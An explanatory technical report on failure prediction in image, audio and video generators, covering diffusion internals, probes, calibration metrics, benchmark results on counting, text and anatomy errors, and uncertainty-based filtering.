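# Can image, audio and video generators know when they will fail?

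## What would it mean for a generator to know it will fail?

Image, audio and video generators are AI models that produce pictures, speech, music, other sounds or video clips, usually from a written prompt. *LatentStore* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 34 million images a day for Midjourney alone. Nearly all of these models return a finished product whether or not it is right. A picture of a hand with six fingers or a narration that skips a sentence opens or plays like any other file.

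Researchers have begun to look for ways to predict such failures. Here, a failure is an output that violates the request or has an obvious defect, as judged by some stated test. Failure prediction means scoring how likely a failure is without a human first looking at the output. Whether a generator can score its own work this way depends on how it produces its output and on what counts as knowing.

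### From a prompt to a picture

Suppose someone types "twelve cups on a table" into a diffusion generator, the most common design for images. Many commercial services first have a language model expand the prompt into a longer description, as Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade describe in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026). That person will still judge the picture against the original five words.

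The generator itself has three parts. A text encoder, usually a pretrained language model, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. A denoising network then produces a compact grid of numbers, called the latent, instead of pixels. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the latent for a picture 1,024 pixels square has 128 by 128 positions with 16 numbers at each. A decoder turns the latent into the picture.

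An image generator starts with a grid of random noise, which is determined by a number called the seed. The network then changes the grid over 20 to 50 denoising steps. At each step, it uses the current grid, the noise level and the encoded prompt to compute which way to move every value. Wang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 takes four to six seconds per image for these steps and well under a tenth of a second for decoding.

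The network learns to do this from real pictures. In flow matching, the variant of diffusion behind many recent image models, training blends a picture's latent $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

Here $\sigma$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the network learns to output the difference $\epsilon - x_0$. Generation runs the blend backwards from $\sigma = 1$. At any step, subtracting $\sigma$ times the network's output from the current grid gives an estimate of the finished latent, as *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) describes. This estimate is important for failure prediction. Early on, it is a blur, roughly an average of the pictures still possible. It sharpens in later steps, and decoding it shows the cups forming.

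Some samplers add no randomness after the seed. The prompt and seed then determine the number of cups in the picture before the first step, even if nobody can yet say what it is. Other samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the outcome stays undetermined for longer. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Jazbec, Wong-Toi et al., 2025) draws this distinction.

Many speech models instead produce tokens one after another. A codec, a program that compresses sound, represents speech as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model predicts each token from the text and the tokens so far. The model in the *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) produces 50 tokens for each second of speech from a vocabulary of 65,536. The *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) likens this procedure to language modelling. Some image generators also work this way. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-4o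 system card (2025) described that model's image generation as autoregressive, or token by token, and contrasted it with the diffusion model DALL·E.

A token-by-token audio model computes a probability for every candidate token, so it produces a number resembling confidence without extra computation. That number applies only to the next fiftieth of a second, given everything before it. A model that has just skipped a sentence can carry on fluently, with high probability at each token. It also has no counterpart to the blurry early estimate of the whole, since the end of the recording does not exist until the model generates it.

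### Why there is no ready-made probability of being right

The diffusion generator never computes the chance that its picture will contain twelve cups. Its training loss is the squared distance between the direction the network proposed and the true one, across the whole grid. That pushes the network towards pictures resembling training pictures with similar captions, and a table with eleven cups looks much like a table with twelve. Some developers add a later round of training in which an automatic scorer rewards correct pictures. This can raise the share of good outputs, but the released generator doesn't include the scorer and still outputs only an image.

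A diffusion model does imply a likelihood, a measure of how probable it makes any given image, but this seems to be a poor guide to whether the image is correct. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered sampling towards the images that their models made most likely. They got cartoon-like drawings and blurry or blank images, although the training data contained no cartoons. On one set of face photographs, likelihood closely tracked the amount of information in the image (a correlation of 97%), with plainer images scoring higher. Diffusion likelihoods are approximations, but *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) describes another type of model, with exact likelihoods, that gave untypical images higher values than photorealistic ones. On this evidence, a half-empty table might well get a higher likelihood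 than a correct one.

Comparing the likelihood of one picture under two prompts, "eleven cups" and "twelve cups", comes closer to testing whether a generator knows it will fail. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a study of what number words do in image generators, cites earlier work in which such a comparison distinguished counts only coarsely.

### Signal, report, action

"Knowing" can mean three things here, none of which requires awareness: a signal of coming failure can be read from the model's internal state, the model reports the danger, or the model acts on it.

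Researchers look for a readable signal of failure by training a probe, a small predictor that takes the generator's internal state as its input. *Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used attention maps from the first denoising steps, which show which parts of the picture draw on each word of the prompt. When an object was going to come out badly or go missing, the map for its word tended to be scattered instead of concentrated in one place. The generator does not use this signal itself, so a separate network had to learn from examples how the maps relate to failures.

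A model can encode information that doesn't affect its output, as Yue and Vance clearly show with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A simple regression on the model's encoding of a prompt put large number words in the right order in 89% of pairs. Yet past ten objects, the prompt asking for more objects produced more in only about half of the pairs whose counts differed. The encoded information concerns the request rather than the failure, but a model could also encode a signal that it will fail without that signal affecting the image.

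A plain image or video generator outputs pixels and has no separate way to indicate uncertainty. In *How Confident are Video Models?*, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) asked a video model for "Jeff Einstein" walking on a beach. It produced a video of Albert Einstein, with no sign that anything was wrong. Unified models, which both interpret and generate images, can at least give a warning in words.

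A problem may appear in a model's written reasoning without changing the image it produces. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, tested unified multimodal models on mazes with no open path. In one example, the written reasoning includes the blocking wall, but the model draws the route straight through it. Shi and colleagues define abstaining as stating that the request is impossible and producing no image, so returning the original image unchanged does not count. Some of the models they tested have interfaces that always produce an image, even after a written refusal, so they relaxed the rule when scoring and gave credit for a refusal even when an image followed.

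### When the warning comes, and whose it is

A prediction of failure can use the prompt alone, intermediate results during generation, or the finished output. Before any denoising, *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* (2026) computes an index from the text encoder's output for the prompt, which rises for unusual combinations of objects and attributes. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) combines attention maps with the estimate of the final image at a chosen denoising step to predict which objects will be missing. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) decodes the intermediate state of a video at every step. Checks on finished outputs use either a quality estimator, which scores the output without a correct version to compare it with, or a judge model, which answers a question about the picture, such as "are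 there twelve cups?"

Waiting until later in generation to predict failure provides more information but uses more computing time. A predictor that uses only the prompt has no access to the seed, so it can at best estimate how often the prompt fails.

It makes sense to credit a generator with knowing about a failure only when the score that flags it comes from the generator's own weights or internal states. A probe on its attention maps meets that test, at the level of a readable signal, and so does a unified model that inspects the picture it has just made. If a separate judge with its own weights, given only the prompt and the picture, finds the wrong number of cups in a picture, the knowledge belongs to the system as a whole, because the judge would return the same verdict if a human had drawn the cups. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better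 Text Rendering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Images 2.0 can double-check its output, but this describes the product and not necessarily the generator. OpenAI also runs a separate safety model over the product's inputs and outputs, but that model checks for policy violations and would not flag the wrong number of cups.

The text encoder is hard to classify because it is part of the generator, yet several generators may share one. Abdulrahman and colleagues moved a retrained encoder from one image model to two others without further training, because all three use the same base encoder. An index computed from the encoder alone would therefore be identical for all three, even on a prompt that only one of them draws correctly. Such an index measures how hard the prompt is more than what a particular generator can do.

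### Requests that fail for different reasons

Shi and colleagues define requests with no valid answer as those for which no image could meet every constraint, however capable the model. One of their examples asks for a change to the third pond from the left in a picture with only one pond. A request for "exactly twelve cups, an odd number in all" would also qualify. The right response is to decline and explain why.

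The prompt "twelve cups on a table" has valid answers, but a given model may produce one on hardly any seed. Yue and Vance report that when asked for more than ten objects, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generates the exact number in 4% of images. The useful response in such cases is to report the limit or pass the prompt to another model or method.

Other requests succeed with some seeds and fail with the rest. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) compared two seeds on prompts for two objects in Stable Diffusion 2.1, now an old model. One seed gave 14 correct images out of 16 and the other gave 3. The effect carried over to new objects. In a separate test with prompts for four objects, the best of five seeds was right 38.3% of the time on unfamiliar categories and the worst 17.5%. Refusing such a request would be a mistake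 when another seed might work.

Whether a request is beyond the model or just needs a lucky seed depends partly on how many attempts are feasible. If the 4% success rate held for cups, a correct picture would take 25 attempts on average, or about two minutes of computing at the speeds above, plus some way to recognise the correct one.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from a vague request or from real randomness. Mei and colleagues give the example of the prompt "a cat doing something", which a cat eating and a cat jumping satisfy equally well. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. In their example, a model that has seen only cats and dogs is asked for a roaring lion, and it might produce a large meowing cat on one run and a barking one on the next. More training data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

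They separate the two by imagining that the model first turns the prompt $\ell$ into a fully detailed prompt $Z$ and then turns that into a video $V$. With $h$ for entropy, a measure of spread, they write

$$h(V \mid \ell) = h(V \mid Z) + h(Z \mid \ell)$$

The first term on the right is epistemic uncertainty and the second is aleatoric. The chain rule for entropy also subtracts the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains after seeing the video, so the sum is exact only when that remaining uncertainty is zero.

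Neither quantity is a probability of failure. The prompt "Some cups on a table" gives pictures that vary widely but are all correct. A model that drew Albert Einstein for "Jeff Einstein" at every seed would show hardly any spread but be wrong every time.

### Ranking and calibration

Most studies grade a failure score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose a generator makes five pictures of cups. Three are failures, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two are correct, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a failure with a success, and the failure has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

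A predictor's score means little unless we know what counted as a failure. The prompt index in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix* scored 1.0 at telling common combinations from rare ones, which is not the same as predicting errors. It scored 0.89 at predicting wrong attributes in the images, as labelled by another AI model. Cui and colleagues report values above 0.9, but their probe learned to predict the scores of an automatic reward model, so it also misses failures that the reward model misses.

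A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its outputs that prove correct. If it gives each of 100 pictures an 80% chance of being right, about 80 of them should be. Good ranking does not guarantee calibration. Read as probabilities of failure, the five scores above predict 2.7 failures, close to the actual three. Dividing every score by ten leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the scores then predict only 0.27 failures. Conversely, a score of 0.6 for every picture matches the failure rate exactly but does not rank the pictures at all.

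The literature does not always distinguish calibration from ranking. Mei and colleagues measure calibration by rank correlation, which tests whether accuracy falls as uncertainty rises, because the usual calibration error assumes answers are either right or wrong and they grade videos on a continuous scale. A score that is "calibrated" in their sense ranks outputs well but may be far off as a probability. Such a score is enough for a service to hold back the riskiest tenth of its pictures. But a service that promises customers no more than one wrong picture in twenty needs accurate probabilities, or a set of checked outputs for choosing its cut-off.

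## What do generators still get wrong, and is there a pattern?

How often an image generator fails depends heavily on the prompts. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing everyday requests. It uses 2,000 general prompts in English and Chinese, on subjects such as portraits, food and logos, in proportions based on real usage. An AI judge answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each picture. On average, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 satisfied 97% of the checklist, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 satisfied 96%.

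The share of pictures with no errors must be lower, because each prompt had between 2 and 20 questions. If a model passed each question 97% of the time, independently, it would pass every question on a nine-question prompt only 76% of the time. The true share of faultless pictures is likely somewhat higher than that, because errors probably cluster on hard prompts. Severe structural damage was rarer. The judge put about 4% of GPT-Image-2's pictures in the two lowest of six quality levels, compared with 19% for HiDream-O1, an open model. More than half of the prompts came from the two hardest of five difficulty levels, so casual requests may well go better.

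For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) used AI help to write 801 prompts meant to be as hard as possible while leaving no doubt about what counts as correct. One is for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. Another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. Under the strict score, a picture counts only if it meets every hard requirement. Google's Nano Banana Pro managed this on 23.9% of prompts and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 on 14.9%, while the best open image models reached 3.5%.

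Hu and colleagues caution that these scores don't represent easy prompts, so they don't mean that three in four of all generated pictures are wrong. The scores are more useful for showing which demands are hard and how fast models improve. GPT-Image-1, from 2025, scored 5.2% on the same prompts. Even the newest figures here are slightly out of date, since *Can Image Generators Hold a Scene Together When Space Is Broken Apart?* (2026) already uses GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1.

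### Counting

Liang and colleagues found that counting and negation (leaving out something the prompt rules out) were the weakest abilities across all the models they tested. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested counting on a much larger scale, with 640,000 prompts covering 1,600 kinds of object and every number from 1 to 100. It tested five commercial systems, two open models and two methods designed to improve counting. Three object detectors counted the generated objects. The score is roughly one minus the relative error, so generating nine cups when the prompt asked for twelve would score 0.75.

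Every system got worse as the number of requested objects rose. FLUX.2 [dev], an open model, scored 0.56 on requests for 1 to 25 objects of one kind and 0.08 on requests for 76 to 100. CountGen, one of the specialised methods, fell from 0.69 to 0.13. The commercial systems all scored below 0.75 in the lowest range and at most 0.16 in the highest.

These scores overstate how often generators fail on ordinary requests. Half of the prompts include words such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped", which make objects harder to count, and few people want an image with 80 objects. People also struggle to count dense crowds. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between human annotators fell from 0.82 for requests of up to 25 objects to 0.33 for those above 75. Wadhwa and colleagues treat everything above 50 as a stress test. The OpenAI images date from early 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL·E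 3, so they don't show how well GPT-Image-2 counts.

Wadhwa and colleagues offer a simple model of why large numbers are so much harder. Suppose a picture has room for $M$ separate objects and the generator drops $n$ objects into those places at random. Two objects that land in the same place merge into one. The expected number lost is then about

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

which grows with the square of the request. With room for 100 objects, a request for 12 cups loses about 0.7 of a cup on average, and the picture has all 12 about half the time. A request for 25 loses about three, and the picture is exact only 4% of the time.

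Fewer objects merge if the generator coordinates their placement so that each new object tends to take an empty place. That would explain why prompts specifying a grid scored 0.45 on average, compared with 0.31 for a natural scene and 0.32 for a random arrangement. But the collision model explains only missing objects, not extra ones, and Wadhwa and colleagues do not claim that collisions are the only cause. Collisions are very unlikely to be the main cause in FLUX.1-dev, an older open model, because Yue and Vance found that it typically drew one or two objects when prompted for thirty.

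### What the number word controls

Yue and Vance tested how the number in a prompt affects the image by changing only that number. Their sampler adds no randomness after the seed, so they could generate "twelve desks" and "twenty-five desks" from identical starting noise and attribute any difference to the number word. They did this in five open models, and people who never saw the prompts counted the objects in 3,088 of the images.

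Their main measure is how often the larger request produced more objects in pairs of pictures generated from the same noise but with different requested counts. A model that ignored the number would score about 50%. For comparison, they simulated an estimator that aims for the right number but misses by a wide margin. It scored 72% to 80% on requests for 12 to 25 objects.

| Model | Larger request gives more objects, requests of 2–8 | Same, requests of 12–25 | Exact count, requests of 12–30 |
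|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |

All five models follow the requested number when it is small. Above ten, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stop following it, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium typically draws between four and nine objects whatever the request. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image keep following it up to 25, about as loosely as the sloppy estimator. Those two use language models as their text encoders, which may help, but they also differ from the others in many other ways. The figures come from 16 object types and one seed, so the margins are wide (43% to 69% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in the middle column).

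The rate of exact counts alone would hide much of this difference. The model that roughly approximates the requested number is exact only 5% to 7% of the time, barely more often than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose counts are effectively unrelated to the request. For failure prediction, "wrong count" therefore covers both an image with 18 cups and an image with six when the prompt asked for 20.

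If the number word in the prompt doesn't set the count, the starting noise might. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that it does in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned three models on synthetic pictures of up to 50 line-art objects on a grey background. Training on 1,000 pictures cut FLUX.1-dev's average error from 13.8 objects to 4.3, but training on 500,000 did no better, and exact accuracy stayed below 23% for every size of training set. When prompts requested 30 to 50 objects, each starting noise tended to produce a particular number, and half of the images clustered around these numbers regardless of the prompt.

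Yue and Vance's results only partly agree with those of Zhao and colleagues. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing a large number preserved the layout. Thumbnails of the two pictures had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.10 when the seed changed. But the count typically changed by a factor of about 1.6, similar to the change with a new seed, and in no consistent direction. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Zhao and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned on plain synthetic pictures, while Yue and Vance used models as released.

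Yue and Vance then kept the coarse structure of the noise, meaning anything larger than about an eighth of the picture, and redrew only the finer detail. The layout stayed as stable as it had under a new number, but the count changed about two-thirds as much. So the coarse noise determines where the desks go, but the number of desks also depends on noise too fine to affect the layout.

The number word does reach the network and takes effect in the first denoising steps, but it seems to lack a precise value there. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1 [schnell], a faster relative of FLUX.1-dev. They trained small networks to imitate parts of the generator with only a few units active at a time, so that each unit tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as a cat's eyes. They could then trace which units influence which, and turn units up or down during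 generation to see how the picture changed. Yue and Vance summarise the finding of one case study, on counting errors, as that the units for number words distinguish more objects from fewer but have no sharp values.

This is one case study from an exploratory search, but it fits the evidence from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose encoded prompts also placed large numbers in roughly the right order. If a generator represents "twenty" as little more than "a lot", it can't be expected to draw exactly twenty objects.

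An image generator can draw twenty objects if it gets the arrangement in a form other than the text prompt. When Yue and Vance started Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from a noisy grid containing the right number of objects, 59% of the pictures had the exact count, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. Zhao and colleagues raised accuracy on their synthetic test from 20.0% to 85.3% by building a layout into the noise. Evidently, these models can render a large group of objects but have difficulty turning a number into that many separate positions.

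### Several kinds of object at once

Generators usually count less accurately when a prompt names a second kind of object. In NumBench, on requests for up to 25 objects, FLUX.2 [dev]'s score fell from 0.56 with one kind to 0.45 with two kinds, each with its own number. Wadhwa and colleagues also describe objects merging and categories mixing. The drop isn't inevitable, since Bounded Attention, one of the two specialised methods, did slightly better with two kinds than with one in that range.

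The best commercial models now handle most combinations of objects and attributes. GPT-Image-2 satisfied 97% of the checklist on the WeGenBench prompts that assign particular colours or materials to particular objects. The remaining errors tend to come from longer lists. Given a prompt for five mariachi musicians, each with a different instrument, both GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 4.5 gave instruments to the wrong players or left some out.

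Generators can also fail to follow a simple instruction and instead draw an object the way it usually looks. GPT-Image-2 drew a yellow-green tennis ball when the prompt specified a white one. A white ball is simple to draw, so someone judging a prompt by its length or complexity can easily miss this kind of error.

### Correct letters, wrong facts

Image models used to garble most writing. The leading ones now produce clean letters but make other kinds of errors. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,600 posters, slides, infographics and similar designs, with a median of 240 characters of required text. It gave separate scores out of 100 for letter shape, full-text accuracy, text layout and style, and whether the design preserved the facts and the connections between them.

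On English prompts, Qwen-Image scored 84 for letter shapes and 90 for layout but only 39 for the text and 61 for meaning, so its designs can look finished even when the wording is wrong. GPT-Image-2 scored 98, 97, 71 and 99 on the same four measures. Its lower text score may partly reflect extra words, which that measure also penalises. Liang and colleagues report that automatic prompt expansion can add unrequested text to the picture.

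Some errors leave the numbers correct but give them the wrong label or unit. In one example, Boogu-Image, an open model, wrote the requested 2.0% and 0.5% but labelled them as inflation instead of GDP growth. Seedream 5.0 Pro gave a drive's capacity as 2 KB instead of 2 TB. A text comparison can catch the changed unit but may miss the mislabelled percentages.

Zhaoqianqian and colleagues tested this by editing 24 reference images. They swapped blocks of text so that all the words were still present but attached to the wrong things. The text accuracy score changed by 0.2 points, while the score for correct associations fell by 100 points.

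Some generators also get the same facts wrong more often when an image must contain more text. In a smaller experiment on 12 scenes, four key facts stayed fixed while the target length of the text rose from 256 to 1,024 characters. Accuracy on those facts fell by 23 points for Boogu-Image and 13 for Seedream 5.0 Pro. With so few scenes, the drop for Boogu-Image could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 41 points. On a menu, Seedream changed "RMB 12 per skewer" to "RMB 12 per portion". GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro were barely affected, preserving 189 and 191 of the 192 facts checked across all lengths and layouts.

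Pictures with well-formed letters can still get the content wrong. Of the 21 Boogu pictures in this experiment that scored at least 90 for letter shapes, 15 replaced correct text with other readable text or attached a fact to the wrong item.

### Bodies

People are still harder for image generators to draw than objects. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 participants looked for defects in 600 images from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. The images in which most participants saw no defect included 136 of objects and scenes but only 18 of people and hands.

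*Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured anatomical errors with 500 prompts involving gestures, full-body poses and contact with objects or other parts of the body. An AI judge told to flag only glaring errors flagged 41.7% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures and 87.3% of SDXL's. Human raters flagged 45.2% and 97.5%, respectively. Both generators are old, so these aren't failure rates for current generators.

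The failure rate in the same study varied with the choice of prompts. On 1,250 independently collected descriptions of dancers, acrobats, actors and similar subjects, the AI judge failed 22.3% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures, about half the rate on the purpose-built prompts. Even the collected descriptions involve unusual poses more often than most people's requests do.

Newer models still have trouble drawing people who are touching. *MPIE-Bench* (2026) tests ten image editors on scenes such as embraces and wrestling, in which limbs fuse and extra hands appear where bodies meet. Its scoring method reconstructs a three-dimensional body for each person and checks the anatomy. The best editor scored 0.65 out of 1, while an AI judge with a checklist rated the same images above 0.95. Tangled bodies are difficult to reconstruct, so some of the lost points may be measurement error. But the researchers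 found obviously fused limbs in images that the AI judge rated almost perfect. The 4% rate of severe structural failures for GPT-Image-2 also came from an AI judge, so it may be too low for images of people touching.

### Misunderstanding the request or failing to draw it

Hu and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate two sources of failure. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the GenOlympiad prompts before passing them to GPT-Image-2.5. The strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 with the same image model and scoring. When PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model made for rewriting prompts, was used instead, the score was only 15.1, so rewriting the prompt wasn't enough by itself.

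The dice show how a rewrite can help. The original prompt specifies 23 dice with a total of 131 and leaves the generator to work out the faces. A language model can work out that sixteen sixes and seven fives add up to 131 and put that in the prompt. With rewriting, the strict score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 on prompts like this, where the picture depends on a calculation, and from 30.4 to 62.2 on text. In all these extra successes, GPT-Image-2.5 could draw the right picture once another model had worked out what should be in it.

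The score for quantities and precise measurements rose only from 13.2 to 24.3, which fits the evidence that knowing the number is not the main obstacle. The score for spatial and three-dimensional reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5. That fall is about five pictures, given roughly 90 prompts in each category, and the more lenient score hardly changed, so the safest reading is that rewriting didn't help.

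The separation is imperfect. A rewritten prompt may also describe a layout that is easier to draw, in which case some of the gain comes from better rendering. When a rewritten prompt still fails, the language model may have got the answer wrong. GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures by writing code, scored 40.5 overall and 40.8 on quantities. Code can place each object explicitly, so many of the prompts that image generators fail are clearly achievable, though the code-drawn pictures were less attractive.

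### Failures of the request and failures of the seed

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium will almost certainly fail if asked for twenty desks, whatever the seed, and so will GPT-Image-2.5 if the prompt requires a calculation it can't do. A useful predictor for these failures checks whether the prompt asks for more objects or more text than the particular model can handle, or leaves something for the model to work out. For calculations, it may be better to rewrite the prompt than to refuse it.

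Anatomical errors seem to be different because the prompt only partly predicts them. An embrace is more likely to go wrong than a portrait, but FLUX.1-dev got more than half of even the prompts designed to test anatomy right. Some of the remaining variation comes from the starting noise. Li and colleagues retrained FLUX.1-dev to make fewer anatomical errors, and noticed that when a seed had given the original model an extremely distorted body, the retrained model often still had trouble with the same body parts, though they show only a few examples. To predict failures like these, a system has to examine the noise, the unfinished picture or the finished one.

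A good overall AUROC can hide this difference. Suppose half of the prompts in a test fail 96% of the time and the other half fail 10% of the time. A predictor that only sorts prompts into those two groups has an AUROC of about 0.93. If someone generates ten pictures from one of the easier prompts, about one will be bad, but the predictor gives all ten the same score. A service could use it to decide which requests to send elsewhere, but not to choose which picture to deliver.

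Predicting counting errors may require both kinds of predictor. For models that sometimes get large numbers right, such as Qwen-Image, the prompt affects how likely the count is to be correct, and the seed determines whether a particular image gets it right. If their counts also depend on fine detail in the noise, as they do in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a predictor that uses only the rough layout from the first few steps could predict where objects will go but not how many there will be.

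## Does a model's uncertainty pick out its bad images?

The random seed can determine whether a generated hand has five fingers, so a useful failure score must be able to differ between two images made from the same prompt. One candidate is the generator's epistemic uncertainty, which researchers estimate by comparing slightly different versions of the same model. Unlike a trained probe, this estimate needs no labelled examples of failures.

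Many settings of a network's weights would fit its training data almost equally well. Given the same noise, versions of a generator with different settings should produce much the same picture where the data were plentiful, but their pictures can differ widely where the data were thin. If several versions produce the same terrier, the training data probably determined it, whereas a picture that is a terrier in one version and a rug in another depends partly on chance differences in training and seems more likely to be malformed.

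The most direct way to get several versions of a model is to train them separately, but Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025) estimate in *EMoE* that each one would cost about 150,000 GPU-hours, or $600,000. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get several versions from existing models.

### Small changes to the last layer

Jazbec and colleagues call their score generative uncertainty. They start from the trained weights $\hat\theta$ and surround them with a bell-shaped distribution of alternatives, a standard shortcut called the Laplace approximation:

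$$q(\theta \mid D) = \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \left(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, and $\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values. The more steeply the loss rises when a weight changes, the closer the alternatives for that weight lie to its trained value.

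This matrix would be far too big to compute for a large generator. Jazbec and colleagues therefore vary only the last layer, as *BayesDiff* (Kou, Gan and colleagues, 2023) had done. In UViT, one of the image models they tested, the last layer has about 18,000 of the model's 500 million parameters. They also ignore interactions between weights and estimate the curvature from only 1% or 2% of the training images.

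To score a picture, they draw five sets of last-layer weights from this distribution and run the whole generation again with each set, starting from the same noise $z$. CLIP, a separate network that learned to match pictures with captions, then turns each picture into a list of numbers:

$$e_m = c\big(g_{\theta_m}(z)\big)$$

In this formula, $g$ is the generator and $c$ is CLIP's image encoder. Pictures with similar content get similar lists. If $v_j$ is the variance of the $j$th number across the original picture and its five variants, the score is the entropy of a bell-shaped distribution with that spread:

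$$u(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \ln\!\big(2\pi e\,(v_j + \sigma^2)\big)$$

The constant $\sigma^2$, set to 0.001, keeps the logarithm finite when all the pictures are identical. The user still gets the original picture, and the variants are used only to compute the score. CLIP measures how much the pictures differ, but not whether any of them is right. Since the differences come from the generator's own weights, the score counts as a readable signal from the generator, even though measuring it requires an outside network.

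### Why pixel differences mislead

BayesDiff uses the same last-layer distribution but measures uncertainty at each position of the image grid. Instead of regenerating the picture, Kou and colleagues carry a variance through the denoising steps. In DDIM, a sampler that adds no randomness after the seed, each new grid is a weighted sum of the current grid and the noise that the network predicts in it, $x_{t-1} = a\,x_t + b\,\epsilon_t$. The variance at each position then follows the usual rule for a sum:

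$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{t-1}) = a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_t) + 2ab\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_t, \epsilon_t) + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon_t)$$

The last-layer distribution gives $\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon_t)$. Estimating the covariance takes about ten extra network passes, so Kou and colleagues do it at only some of the steps, so that generation takes at most twice as long as normal. They sum the final variances into one score for the image.

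This score mostly reflects how cluttered a picture is. Kou and colleagues report that the pictures with the highest uncertainty tend to have busy backgrounds, while those with the lowest tend to have a prominent subject on a plain background. Within Stable Diffusion's pictures, uncertainty is highest along the outlines of objects.

The likely reason is that small movements change many pixels in a detailed scene. A slight shift in the leaves behind a bird changes thousands of pixel values without anyone noticing, while a shift in a clear sky changes almost nothing. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a zebra whose black and white stripes swap places, which changes the pixels enormously even though the picture still shows a zebra.

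Jazbec and colleagues tested this explanation by computing their own score from pixels instead of CLIP's features. The most uncertain pictures again had cluttered backgrounds. So how disagreement is measured greatly affects which pictures score as most uncertain, even when the source of the disagreement stays the same.

### Discarding the most uncertain sixth

For their main test, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 images with models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They compared the results using FID, a measure of the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones:

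$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance of image features in the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) sets, and a lower score is better. Two other reported measures are precision, the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space occupied by real ones, and recall, the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. Recall drops when the generated set becomes less varied.

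Jazbec and colleagues compared their score with four others. The first two were BayesDiff and a pixel-wise measure of aleatoric uncertainty by De Vita and Belagiannis, which is based on how much the network's output changes when a small random disturbance is added to the unfinished image. Jazbec and colleagues reimplemented the pixel-wise measure because they couldn't get the original code to run. The other two, the realism and rarity scores, don't use the generator. They compare each finished image with 50,000 real photographs to measure how close it is to them and how uncommon it is.

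| How they chose the 10,000 images | FID, UViT | Precision, UViT | Recall, UViT | FID, ADM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.94% | 73.82% | 11.31 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.77% | 73.72% | 11.20 |
| Pixel-wise aleatoric uncertainty | 9.20 | 61.80% | 73.46% | 11.39 |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.14% | 71.92% | 10.14 |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.29% | 69.12% | 9.76 |
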